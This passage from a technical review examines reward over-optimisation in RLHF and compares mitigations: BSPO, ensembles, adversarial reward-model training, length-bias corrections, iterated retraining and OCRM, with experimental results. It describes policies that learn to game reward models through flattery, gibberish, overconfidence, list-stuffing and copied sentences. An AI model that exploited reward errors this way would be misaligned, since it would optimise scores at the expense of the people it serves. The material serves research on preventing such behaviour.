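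For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations that two policies reach as well as the actions they choose, because small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a KL penalty on the actions left the true reward at −73,400, no better than the starting policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on both situations and actions raised it to −47,600. When a policy writes a single response to a prompt, comparing situations and actions is equivalent to comparing actions alone.

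### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

A distance penalty restrains all changes to the policy, including ones that the reward model can judge accurately. Dai and colleagues propose Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which penalises only tokens that are unlikely in the reward model's training data. They give the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in those training responses. In their main experiments, a token counts as unlikely if this output gives it a probability below one in 10,000.

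PPO's value function predicts the final reward from a partly written response. When the latest token is unsupported, BSPO replaces the target for this prediction with a fixed low value (−15 in the main experiments), so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. In theory, once the policy has stopped using them, the values of supported tokens are the same as in ordinary training, so the method can still find the best policy within the supported region.

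Dai and colleagues first checked whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores. In three ordinary PPO runs, they compared the policy's responses with the starting policy's. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when they contained unsupported ones.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With BSPO, the gold score kept rising at all three proxy sizes and ended higher than with any other method they tried, including a KL penalty. Unsupported tokens stayed rare with BSPO but increased sharply in runs that over-optimised. BSPO policies also kept improving at KL divergences where policies with an ordinary KL penalty were already getting worse.

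Checking one token at a time can miss responses that are unusual only as a whole. A response of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about one in a million, yet BSPO would flag none of those tokens. An answer that flatters the user in ordinary words could also pass. Dai and colleagues also point out that a prompt may be so unfamiliar that the training data support no response to it.

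### Limiting each reward to its useful range

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) limit the reward score rather than the distance from the starting policy. When training combines several rewards, each may be useful only up to a point. As Dai and colleagues describe the method, developers first train policies without restraint and record the score at which quality starts to fall. They then train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the starting policy while bringing each reward to its threshold. If a reward goes above its threshold, training pushes it back down. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes the aim as limiting optimisation to regions where the reward model is reliable.

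In the earlier example of answer length, the best answer had 200 words and a score of 2, so the threshold would be 2. But a policy can average 2 without writing good answers. If it writes 100 words half the time and 300 words the other half, its scores of −4 and 8 average 2, but every answer has a quality of −4.

Dai and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the method. The proxy score stayed near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Their test used a single learned reward model, while Moskovitz and colleagues used several rule-based rewards, so it provides little evidence about whether separate thresholds help. Finding the thresholds also requires a measure of true quality and several training runs that over-optimize the proxy score.

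### Does restraint improve the best policy?

Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits good changes as well as bad ones. With normally distributed scores, the earlier bound of √(2K) limits the average gain to 1 standard deviation when K is half a nat and 2 when K is 2 nats. Chi-squared regularisation restricts rare responses even more. If the one-in-a-million response were truly worth 20, the penalty would still limit its probability to 21 in a million. These limits matter most when the starting policy is weak and good responses are rare. Some developers move the reference policy between rounds of training to allow larger gains.

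A fair test of whether staying close to the starting policy helps compares the best policy from each method, because training without a penalty may produce a good policy before performance declines. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with a language model does not settle whether a penalty helps, because the policy trained without one may have been better earlier in training. It ended with a true reward of 9.16, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy. True reward reached 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27.

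Huang and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference data without a separate reward model and has an implicit KL penalty. They used each method to train a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, Huang and colleagues' method | Win rate, DPO |
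|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results are almost the same, and the difference is not statistically significant. Chi-squared regularisation mainly made the choice of β and training time less critical. This helps when developers cannot measure quality often enough to tune these settings, but it is not evidence that the method produces a better policy when they are well tuned. The experiment also does not show how the method would perform with a separate reward model and newly sampled responses.

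The evidence of a higher peak is strongest for BSPO, because Dai and colleagues tracked gold scores throughout training. In a further test with GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary PPO without a KL penalty beat the starting policy 51% of the time after 79 steps and 47% after 158. BSPO beat it 58% and 62% of the time. Stopping PPO at the better of these two checkpoints would have gained almost nothing over the starting policy. This test did not include a KL-penalised policy, and GPT-4o's judgements may differ from people's. But the result is plausible, because BSPO lets the policy move far from its starting point if its tokens remain familiar to the reward model.

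## Can a fixed reward model be made harder to exploit?

A KL penalty leaves the reward model's mistakes in place but makes them harder for the policy to reach. Developers can also try to reduce the mistakes before policy training starts by combining several reward models, adding training examples of bad responses that score highly, or correcting a known bias such as a preference for long answers. They then freeze the result, so each prompt and response still has a constant score.

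### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. Developers usually fit the members to the same comparisons with different random seeds, which change some of the starting parameters and the order of the data. The members tend to agree where the data determine the score. Elsewhere they may extrapolate differently, so disagreement suggests that the score is partly a guess.

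*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the ensemble members' scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows the reward each method gives two responses, with the variance multiplied by 0.1.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
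|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 9, 6, 0 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 3.6 |

Averaging the scores ranks B higher, while taking the minimum or penalizing variance ranks A higher. A policy trained on the mean can exploit the score of 9 if it is a mistake, but if the 0 is the mistake, the other two rules rank the better response lower.

The minimum and the variance only make sense if the members' scores share a zero point, which comparisons do not determine. Suppose the third member scores every response to this prompt 10 points lower, giving A −6 and B −10. Its score is then the minimum for both responses, and the other two members have no influence. The mean falls equally for A and B, so its ranking does not change. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve the problem by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two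 scores in each comparison towards zero.

### How cautious should the combined score be?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

cautious score = −c × log(average of exp(−score/c))

The average runs over the members, and a smaller c means more caution. The formula describes an imaginary opponent who chooses how much weight each member gets and tries to make the weighted score as low as possible. The opponent pays c times the KL divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights. If c is very large, the weights stay equal and the result is the mean. As c approaches 0, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. In between, the score is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2c, and this is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. For the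 scores 9, 6 and 0, the two versions compare as follows:

| c | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2c) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| 5 | 3.58 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 1.10 | −2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −65.00 |

At c = 5, the approximation is the variance penalty of 0.1 used above. At c = 1, it gives a score lower than every member's, which no weighting of the members could produce.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting c to β, the weight of the KL penalty, so that developers have one fewer number to tune. This default looks too strong. Coste and colleagues got good results from PPO with a β of 0.01, for which the formula gives a variance penalty of 50, but they used a variance penalty of 0.1 in one of their PPO experiments. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few ensemble members. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimate's typical error is 71% of the true variance.

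Taking the minimum of a few scores guards against the worst of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* extends the idea to a set of plausible rewards, and in its experiments this gave better worst-case performance and more stable results than earlier methods. However, the worst reward can depend on the policy, so a method like this may not give each prompt and response a constant score.

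Methods that guard against reward model errors can also be too crude. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a toy problem with a small set of actions, some of which a fixed reward model badly overrates. Ordinary training settled on those actions. A single robustness penalty, applied in the same direction to every action, only partly prevented this, even at the best of the 20 strengths tested. Judging the reliability of each action's advantage separately worked better.

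### How well do ensembles work?

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Their main ensembles had five proxies of 44 million parameters each. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. These figures compare scores at the end of optimisation, when the single models' gold scores may already have fallen from their peak. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation with or without noisy labels, but the mean over-optimised when the labels were noisy.

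PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but removing it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. The variance penalty may have helped because it limited disagreement among the ensemble's members. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training against the mean score, but only about 20% with the penalty. Four members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

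Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times into a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time.

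Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses. An ensemble therefore worked better if its members came from different runs, as the results for best-of-n sampling on the summaries show:

| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

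A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these wins, so it may share some of the ensemble members' mistakes. A separate language model judge also favoured ensembles over single models, but it detected more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning. The separate pretraining that produces the gain is also expensive, and few developers would pretrain five language models to get one reward.

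The choice of rule mattered less than it did for Coste and colleagues. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives. For the smaller reward models, though, the cautious rules did slightly better on summaries. Coste and colleagues used even smaller proxies in their main experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

### Mistakes that all members share

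An ensemble can only average out mistakes that differ between its members. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a shared error b and an independent error with variance s². The mean of K members then has an error of b plus a random part with variance s²/K, so using five members cuts the random variance to a fifth but leaves b unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies. If the members have no shared bias, a growing ensemble leads to the policy that the true reward would produce. Otherwise, it leads to the policy that is best for their biased average.

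The cautious rules do not help here either. If all three members give a bad response a 9, the minimum is 9 and the variance is 0.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such cases. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can agree on wrong scores for responses far from their training data, which optimisation leads the policy to produce.

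Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) got a similar result in *Alignment Tampering* when they tested other robust reward models. When a bias accompanied better answers in the preference data, training amplified the bias, and existing methods, including weight averaging, could not prevent this without making the responses worse.

### Cheaper ways to get similar benefits

An ensemble of five separate models takes five times as much computation to score each response as a single model. Sharing most of the network among several output layers, or heads, that each produce a score reduces this computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained policies with PPO against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three heads, and against three separate models of the same size. Both methods reached similar gold scores and beat a single reward model. But the heads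 are probably more likely than separate models to make the same mistakes, given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about common pretraining.

Weight averaging merges the members of an ensemble into one model. In *WARM*, Rame, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their parameters, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. Averaging the parameters of unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless model, but models fine-tuned from a common starting point are often similar enough for it to work. The method therefore can't easily use members from different pretraining runs. The merged model also gives only one score per response, so developers can't penalize variance among the members' scores unless they keep the separate models.

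Other methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses the features in the model's last layer, which the model multiplies by weights to get the score. A response gets a low uncertainty if its mix of features is common in the preference data, because the data then determine the relevant weights well. If almost none of the responses in the data contained a list, for example, the weight on a feature for lists would be mostly a guess, and a response full of lists would get a high uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead trains one model to produce both a score and its uncertainty.

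Last-layer uncertainty is useful only if the features are good. If they do not distinguish flattery from helpfulness, a flattering response looks familiar and gets low uncertainty. Last-layer uncertainty also differs from the spread that Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward models predict, which reflects conflicts between raters or rating standards. More data would reduce uncertainty about the last layer's weights but would not resolve those conflicts.

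### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for responses that fool the reward model and trains it to score them lower. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between reward models to find these responses. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05). On responses found by the search, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. Large disagreements therefore indicated bad responses, but small ones were mostly noise, which the paper gives as a reason not to use disagreement as a penalty.

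The search trains a separate policy, the attacker, by reinforcement learning. It uses the target reward model and a second reward model. If the target scores a response above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is

target's score − λ × second model's score

Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. At λ = 10, a response that both models score at 2 gets a reward of 2 − 20 = −18, while one that the target scores at 2 and the second model at −1 gets 2 + 10 = 12. The attacker thus learns to write responses that get a high score from the target and a very low one from the second model.

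The researchers keep only the attacks with unusually large disagreement and pair each with an ordinary response that the target scores above average. They label the ordinary response as preferred, so no person has to read either one. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the search. After two rounds, the attacks no longer work.

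The attacker found serious flaws in three leading public reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. People compared 50 attacks on each model with ordinary responses and confirmed that the model had scored the worse response higher in 79% to 100% of cases. This suggests that up to about a fifth of such automatic labels may be wrong or compare responses of similar quality.

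In a test with real preference data, policies trained against the improved reward model kept beating the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In a test with a gold model, the best score improved only slightly. The method therefore mainly delays the point at which the policy gets worse. It takes about three times as much computation as standard RLHF (672 GPU-hours instead of 224). Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. Like an ensemble, the method can also miss a bad response that both reward models score highly.

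### Correcting a known bias

If developers know what a reward model overrates, they can correct for it directly. Length is the most common target. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per token from the score. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes another method, ODIN, which trains a reward model with two heads, one of which learns the preference for length. Developers discard that head before policy training and score responses with the other.

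*HARVE* (2026) corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. The method takes pairs of responses, one good and one that exploits a known weakness, and keeps the pairs in which the reward model scores the exploit higher. The average difference between the two responses' internal features gives a direction associated with the exploit. Removing that direction from the weights of the scoring layer makes the score less sensitive to it. For example, if a model had only two features, quality and flattery, with weights of 3 and 2, the edit would change the weights to 3 and 0. In a real model the directions overlap, so the edit may also remove some information about quality.

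### Reward bias substitution

Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
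|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, which suggests that the policy had not simply lost its knowledge.

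For example, suppose a careful answer of 250 tokens scores 10 and a confident but wrong answer of 100 tokens scores 8. With a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, the careful answer gets 10 − 10 = 0 and the wrong one gets 8 − 4 = 4. The penalty discourages expressing doubt because doing so takes more words. The reward model overrated confidence even before the penalty, but the careful answer's length made up for it.

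Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. The experiment does not show how much of the fall in accuracy this shift caused. Penalising length too strongly may also have lowered accuracy, because shorter answers left less room to work out the facts.

The usual tests of a corrected reward model cannot detect this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can succeed, shift the bias elsewhere or overcorrect while producing identical results on a fixed set of responses, even if the true reward of each one is known. In their proof, only the reference policy differs between these cases, so the same corrected reward model can help one policy and harm another.

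They also retested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. One correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison the correction often went too far. Four of the five reward models now tended to give longer responses to the same general instruction lower scores, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On maths problems, all five still favoured longer responses. The selected responses were better in some cases and worse in others, with maths accuracy falling by 3.6 percentage points in one case.

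To detect substitution, developers have to optimise against the corrected reward model and measure both true quality and other likely biases, such as overconfidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule it out. The corrections may still have worked, as 12 of the works reported better policies but did not measure the relevant side effects. Even a full test covers only the biases that developers think to measure.

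### Pessimism's Paradox

Caution before reinforcement learning might also backfire. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a policy kept closer to its reference policy during offline training is easier to corrupt later. They train the policy with DPO on a fixed dataset and use a high β to keep it close to the reference, which does not make the scores themselves more cautious.

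The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with three values of β, then trained each version further against the mean score of three small reward models. This later training used school maths problems, so they could measure true performance by the share of correct answers. To measure damage, they divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and added up the positive gaps over the run.

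| β in offline training | Damage |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to a high β narrowing the range of responses that the policy writes. They say the reward models disagree more about those responses, which gives the policy more errors to exploit.

The evidence for this is weak. The study covers one family of models and reports no repeated runs, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning the reward had grown less than accuracy relative to their starting values, the opposite of over-optimisation. At the lowest β it reached about −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero, but the damage measure ignores negative gaps.

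The proposed explanation has problems too. The entropy of the policies' next-token choices, a measure of their variety, was almost the same at all three values of β (0.81 to 0.82). The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite conclusion. The later training also used a penalty proportional to the same β, so the versions differed in both stages. A better test would vary β in the offline stage, keep the later penalty fixed and repeat each run with several random seeds.

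## Does retraining the reward model between rounds solve the problem?

Iterated RLHF replaces the reward model between rounds. Developers sample responses from the latest policy, ask people to compare them, refit the reward model on the comparisons and train a policy against the new scores, then repeat the process. Each prompt and response still has a constant score within a round. In experiments, retraining greatly reduces over-optimisation, but some remains after several rounds.

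### Why new comparisons help

In the earlier example of answer length, a reward model fitted to answers of 100 and 150 words learned that longer is always better, which led the policy to write answers of 300 and 350 words. Suppose people now compare 300-word answers with 350-word answers and nearly always prefer the shorter one.

If the developers refit the reward model on the new comparisons alone, it learns that shorter is always better, and the next policy writes answers that are too short. Comparisons of those answers would favour longer ones again, so the policies could alternate indefinitely between writing too much and too little. Pooling the old and new comparisons doesn't help this reward model, because the best straight line through both sets is almost flat and hardly distinguishes between lengths.

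Pooling the old and new comparisons does work if the reward model can learn a curve of the form aL + bL². Many such curves fit either set alone, because each set gives only one equation in a and b. The new comparisons give 50a + 32,500b = −5, and only the true curve satisfies both equations.

### From continuous retraining to weekly rounds

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels while the policy was training. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After the first fit, they refitted the reward model 19 times per run, each time on all the labels collected so far. They collected three-quarters of the additional labels in the first half of each run.

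For comparison, the researchers also fitted reward models just once, using the same number of labels, all on the starting policy's responses. Labellers liked story continuations in a cheerful or descriptive style about equally whether the policy was trained with a fixed or a continuously updated reward model. For summaries, they preferred the policy trained with the updated model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. Each figure compares single training runs, and differences between runs can be large. On the Reddit posts, for example, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000.

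Continuous retraining was also hard to manage. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and by the time the researchers identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from their labels. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trained on each batch. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach.

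Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They thought the reward models' high scores were unreliable because the data contained too few very good responses, which the latest policy could supply. In each round they added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new models. Since reinforcement learning narrows the range of responses a policy gives, they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

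Another experiment tested whether newer data helps when the amount of data stays the same. One policy was trained with a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other policy's reward model was fitted to the same number of comparisons, divided equally between early models, best-of-n sampling and policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The mixed dataset was also more varied and contained better responses, so the result does not show that newer data alone made the difference.

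*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the policy. Meta collected preferences on the latest models' responses before each new round because the reward model's accuracy could otherwise fall quickly. For the first few versions, Meta used best-of-n sampling and fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring responses. It added PPO later. Retraining between rounds is still the usual defence against reward hacking, according to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026).

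Human choices between responses become harder to predict as policies improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from early models, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the weekly rounds. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of choices when annotators rated one response significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference. Later rounds may therefore need more labels for the same improvement.

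### A controlled test over four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi compared different ways of running the rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied preferences over responses to 1,000 instructions, and PPO trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. The researchers ran four rounds of each set-up with eight random seeds, except for one set-up that had four seeds.

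| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Pool all rounds | Best gold scores, especially at 50 to 200 nats |
| | Sample equally from all rounds, keeping the total constant | Slightly better than the newest round alone |
| | Use the newest round only | Much better than a single round |
| Reward model | Use the newest | As good as the combinations at 70 million parameters |
| | Combine all rounds' models | Mean and minimum scores came close to pooling the data at 160 million parameters |
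| Starting policy | Return to the supervised model | Most reliable |
| | Start between the last round's first and final policies | Improved steadily on average |
| | Continue from the last policy | Average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at large divergences with all three ways of choosing the data when the policy restarted from the supervised model.

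The version that used only the newest data isolates the effect of fresh responses, because it had preferences on 1,000 instructions in every round. In the set-up with four seeds, its fourth round was still much better than its first. Pooling data from all rounds had a further advantage, probably mostly because it gave the reward model four times as much data by the fourth round. Sampling from every round without increasing the total helped only slightly.

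Unlike the reward models in an ensemble fit to a single dataset, reward models from different rounds are each trained on a different policy's responses. Their training data is therefore not equally relevant to what the next policy will write, which may be why combining the smaller models helped little.

Policies that had over-optimised were hard to recover, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. If a policy gives nearly the same response every time, its samples get similar scores and advantages close to zero, so the update barely changes the policy. Starting from a mixture of earlier parameters restored some variety, but the worst runs still did not recover.

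Returning to the supervised model each round avoids this problem, but it requires repeating the training and limits how far the policy can improve. The experiment probably makes continuing from the last policy look worse than it would be in practice, because with such a weak KL penalty and no early stopping, the policy often ended a round in a bad state. A developer who picked a good checkpoint in each round would start the next round from a better policy.

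Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a gap between the proxy and gold scores remained. In every round, the two distributions of scores moved apart again at large KL divergences. Wolf and colleagues point out that the rounds are not guaranteed in general to settle on a reward model that stays accurate after optimisation. Existing proofs require that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's responses. This condition can fail under a weak KL penalty, because a small change in score can make one response replace another almost completely.

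The gold model is also always consistent, and all the models were small, so the results are more useful for choosing between these options than for predicting how many rounds a large system needs.

### Mistakes that a new round can miss

A new round usually reveals a mistake in the reward model only after the policy has exploited it. For example, the starting policy wrote the bad response described earlier only once in a million times, so it was unlikely to be sampled before training raised its probability to 99.8%.

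The next round will certainly find the response, but comparing two samples from the new policy is a poor way to correct its score. In 99.6% of pairs, both samples would be the same bad response, so comparing them would give no information about its score. If each pair instead had one response from the new policy and one from the starting policy, nearly all of the comparisons would be informative.

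Comparisons between policies are useful even when the responses vary, because comparing old responses only with each other, and new responses only with each other, doesn't directly show which group is better. Ziegler and colleagues regularly asked labellers to choose among four responses, two from the starting policy and two from the current one, and added these labels to the training data. Meta drew the two responses in each comparison from different versions of its model.

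Another approach is to look for the reward model's rare mistakes before the policy exploits them. In tests on clinical notes and flattery, *How to post-train on a surrogate* found that reward hacking persisted after correcting a judge with labels on the current model's samples, but decreased when the labeled samples were chosen to find rare responses that the judge overrated.

A corrected reward can also fail if training lasts longer than it did when developers made the correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences to correct reward functions, then tested them on new policies trained from scratch and on longer training runs. The corrected functions mostly still worked, but in a simulation of glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. The paper recommends keeping the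 number of training steps the same.

New labels do not help if the labellers prefer the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues' continuously updated policy learned to copy whole sentences from the text it was supposed to summarise. It copied 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. The reward model was learning the labellers' choices correctly, so more rounds with the same labellers would have encouraged more copying.

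### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model without collecting new labels. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), gives more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. They intend this to correct the inconsistency they derived for fixed reward models.

The weight follows from the probability of seeing a comparison. For a policy π, this is

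P(x) × π(y1|x) × π(y0|x) × P(y1 preferred to y0)

The first factor is the probability of the prompt. It does not depend on the policy, and neither does the last factor, because people judge the text in the same way whoever wrote it. Dividing the probability under the current policy πi by that under the starting policy π1 therefore leaves

weight = (πi(y1|x) / π1(y1|x)) × (πi(y0|x) / π1(y0|x))

Multiplying each old comparison's loss by its weight gives, on average, the loss on comparisons from the current policy. If both responses have become ten times likelier, the weight is 10 × 10 = 100. If one has become ten times likelier and the other ten times less likely, the weight is 10 × 1/10 = 1.

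These products make the estimate very noisy. Suppose the starting policy gives response A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the current policy does the reverse. (A and B could be two groups of similar responses.)

| Pair | Share of the old data | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 81% | 1/81 | 1% |
| A and B | 18% | 1 | 18% |
| B and B | 1% | 81 | 81% |

One per cent of the data now determines most of the loss. The usual rule of thumb is to divide the number of comparisons by the average squared weight. That average is about 66 here, so 10,000 old comparisons are about as informative as 150 new ones.

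For a single prompt, the average squared weight is (1 + χ²)², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the current policy from the starting one. This average is at least exp(2 × KL), so the dataset of about 278,000 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues had would have an effective sample size of at most 38,000 at a KL divergence of 1 nat and less than two at 6 nats.

They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, which reduces the noise but no longer fully corrects for the change in the policy. They also retrain the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples. At each new stage, they reset PPO's value function and measure the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage.

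The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, which also judged how often the policy's responses beat reference responses.

| Task and policy | Standard training | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
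| Short chatbot answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and the others are single runs. The gains are consistent, though much smaller for the chatbot. The large gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, OCRM raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

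### How much does the weighting contribute?

OCRM changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of them separately on the summarisation task, with one seed each.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between PPO and the three-stage method. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the differences between seeds in the main experiment.

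The weighting itself may contribute even less, because the main experiments raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 100 into 1.005. They also capped each weight at 10 before this step, so no comparison could have a final weight above 1.0023. A comparison that had become 10^40 times less likely still had a final weight of 0.91.

Stronger weighting did not clearly help. In a separate set of two-stage runs, exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At an exponent of 0.03, a comparison that had become 10^40 times less likely would have a weight of only 0.06, so these runs covered a wide range of weightings.

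The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests another reason why refitting might help. If the first stage uses scores r1 and the second uses r2, with the KL reference moved between them, the ideal policy after both stages is proportional to

π1(y|x) × exp((r1(x, y) + r2(x, y)) / β)

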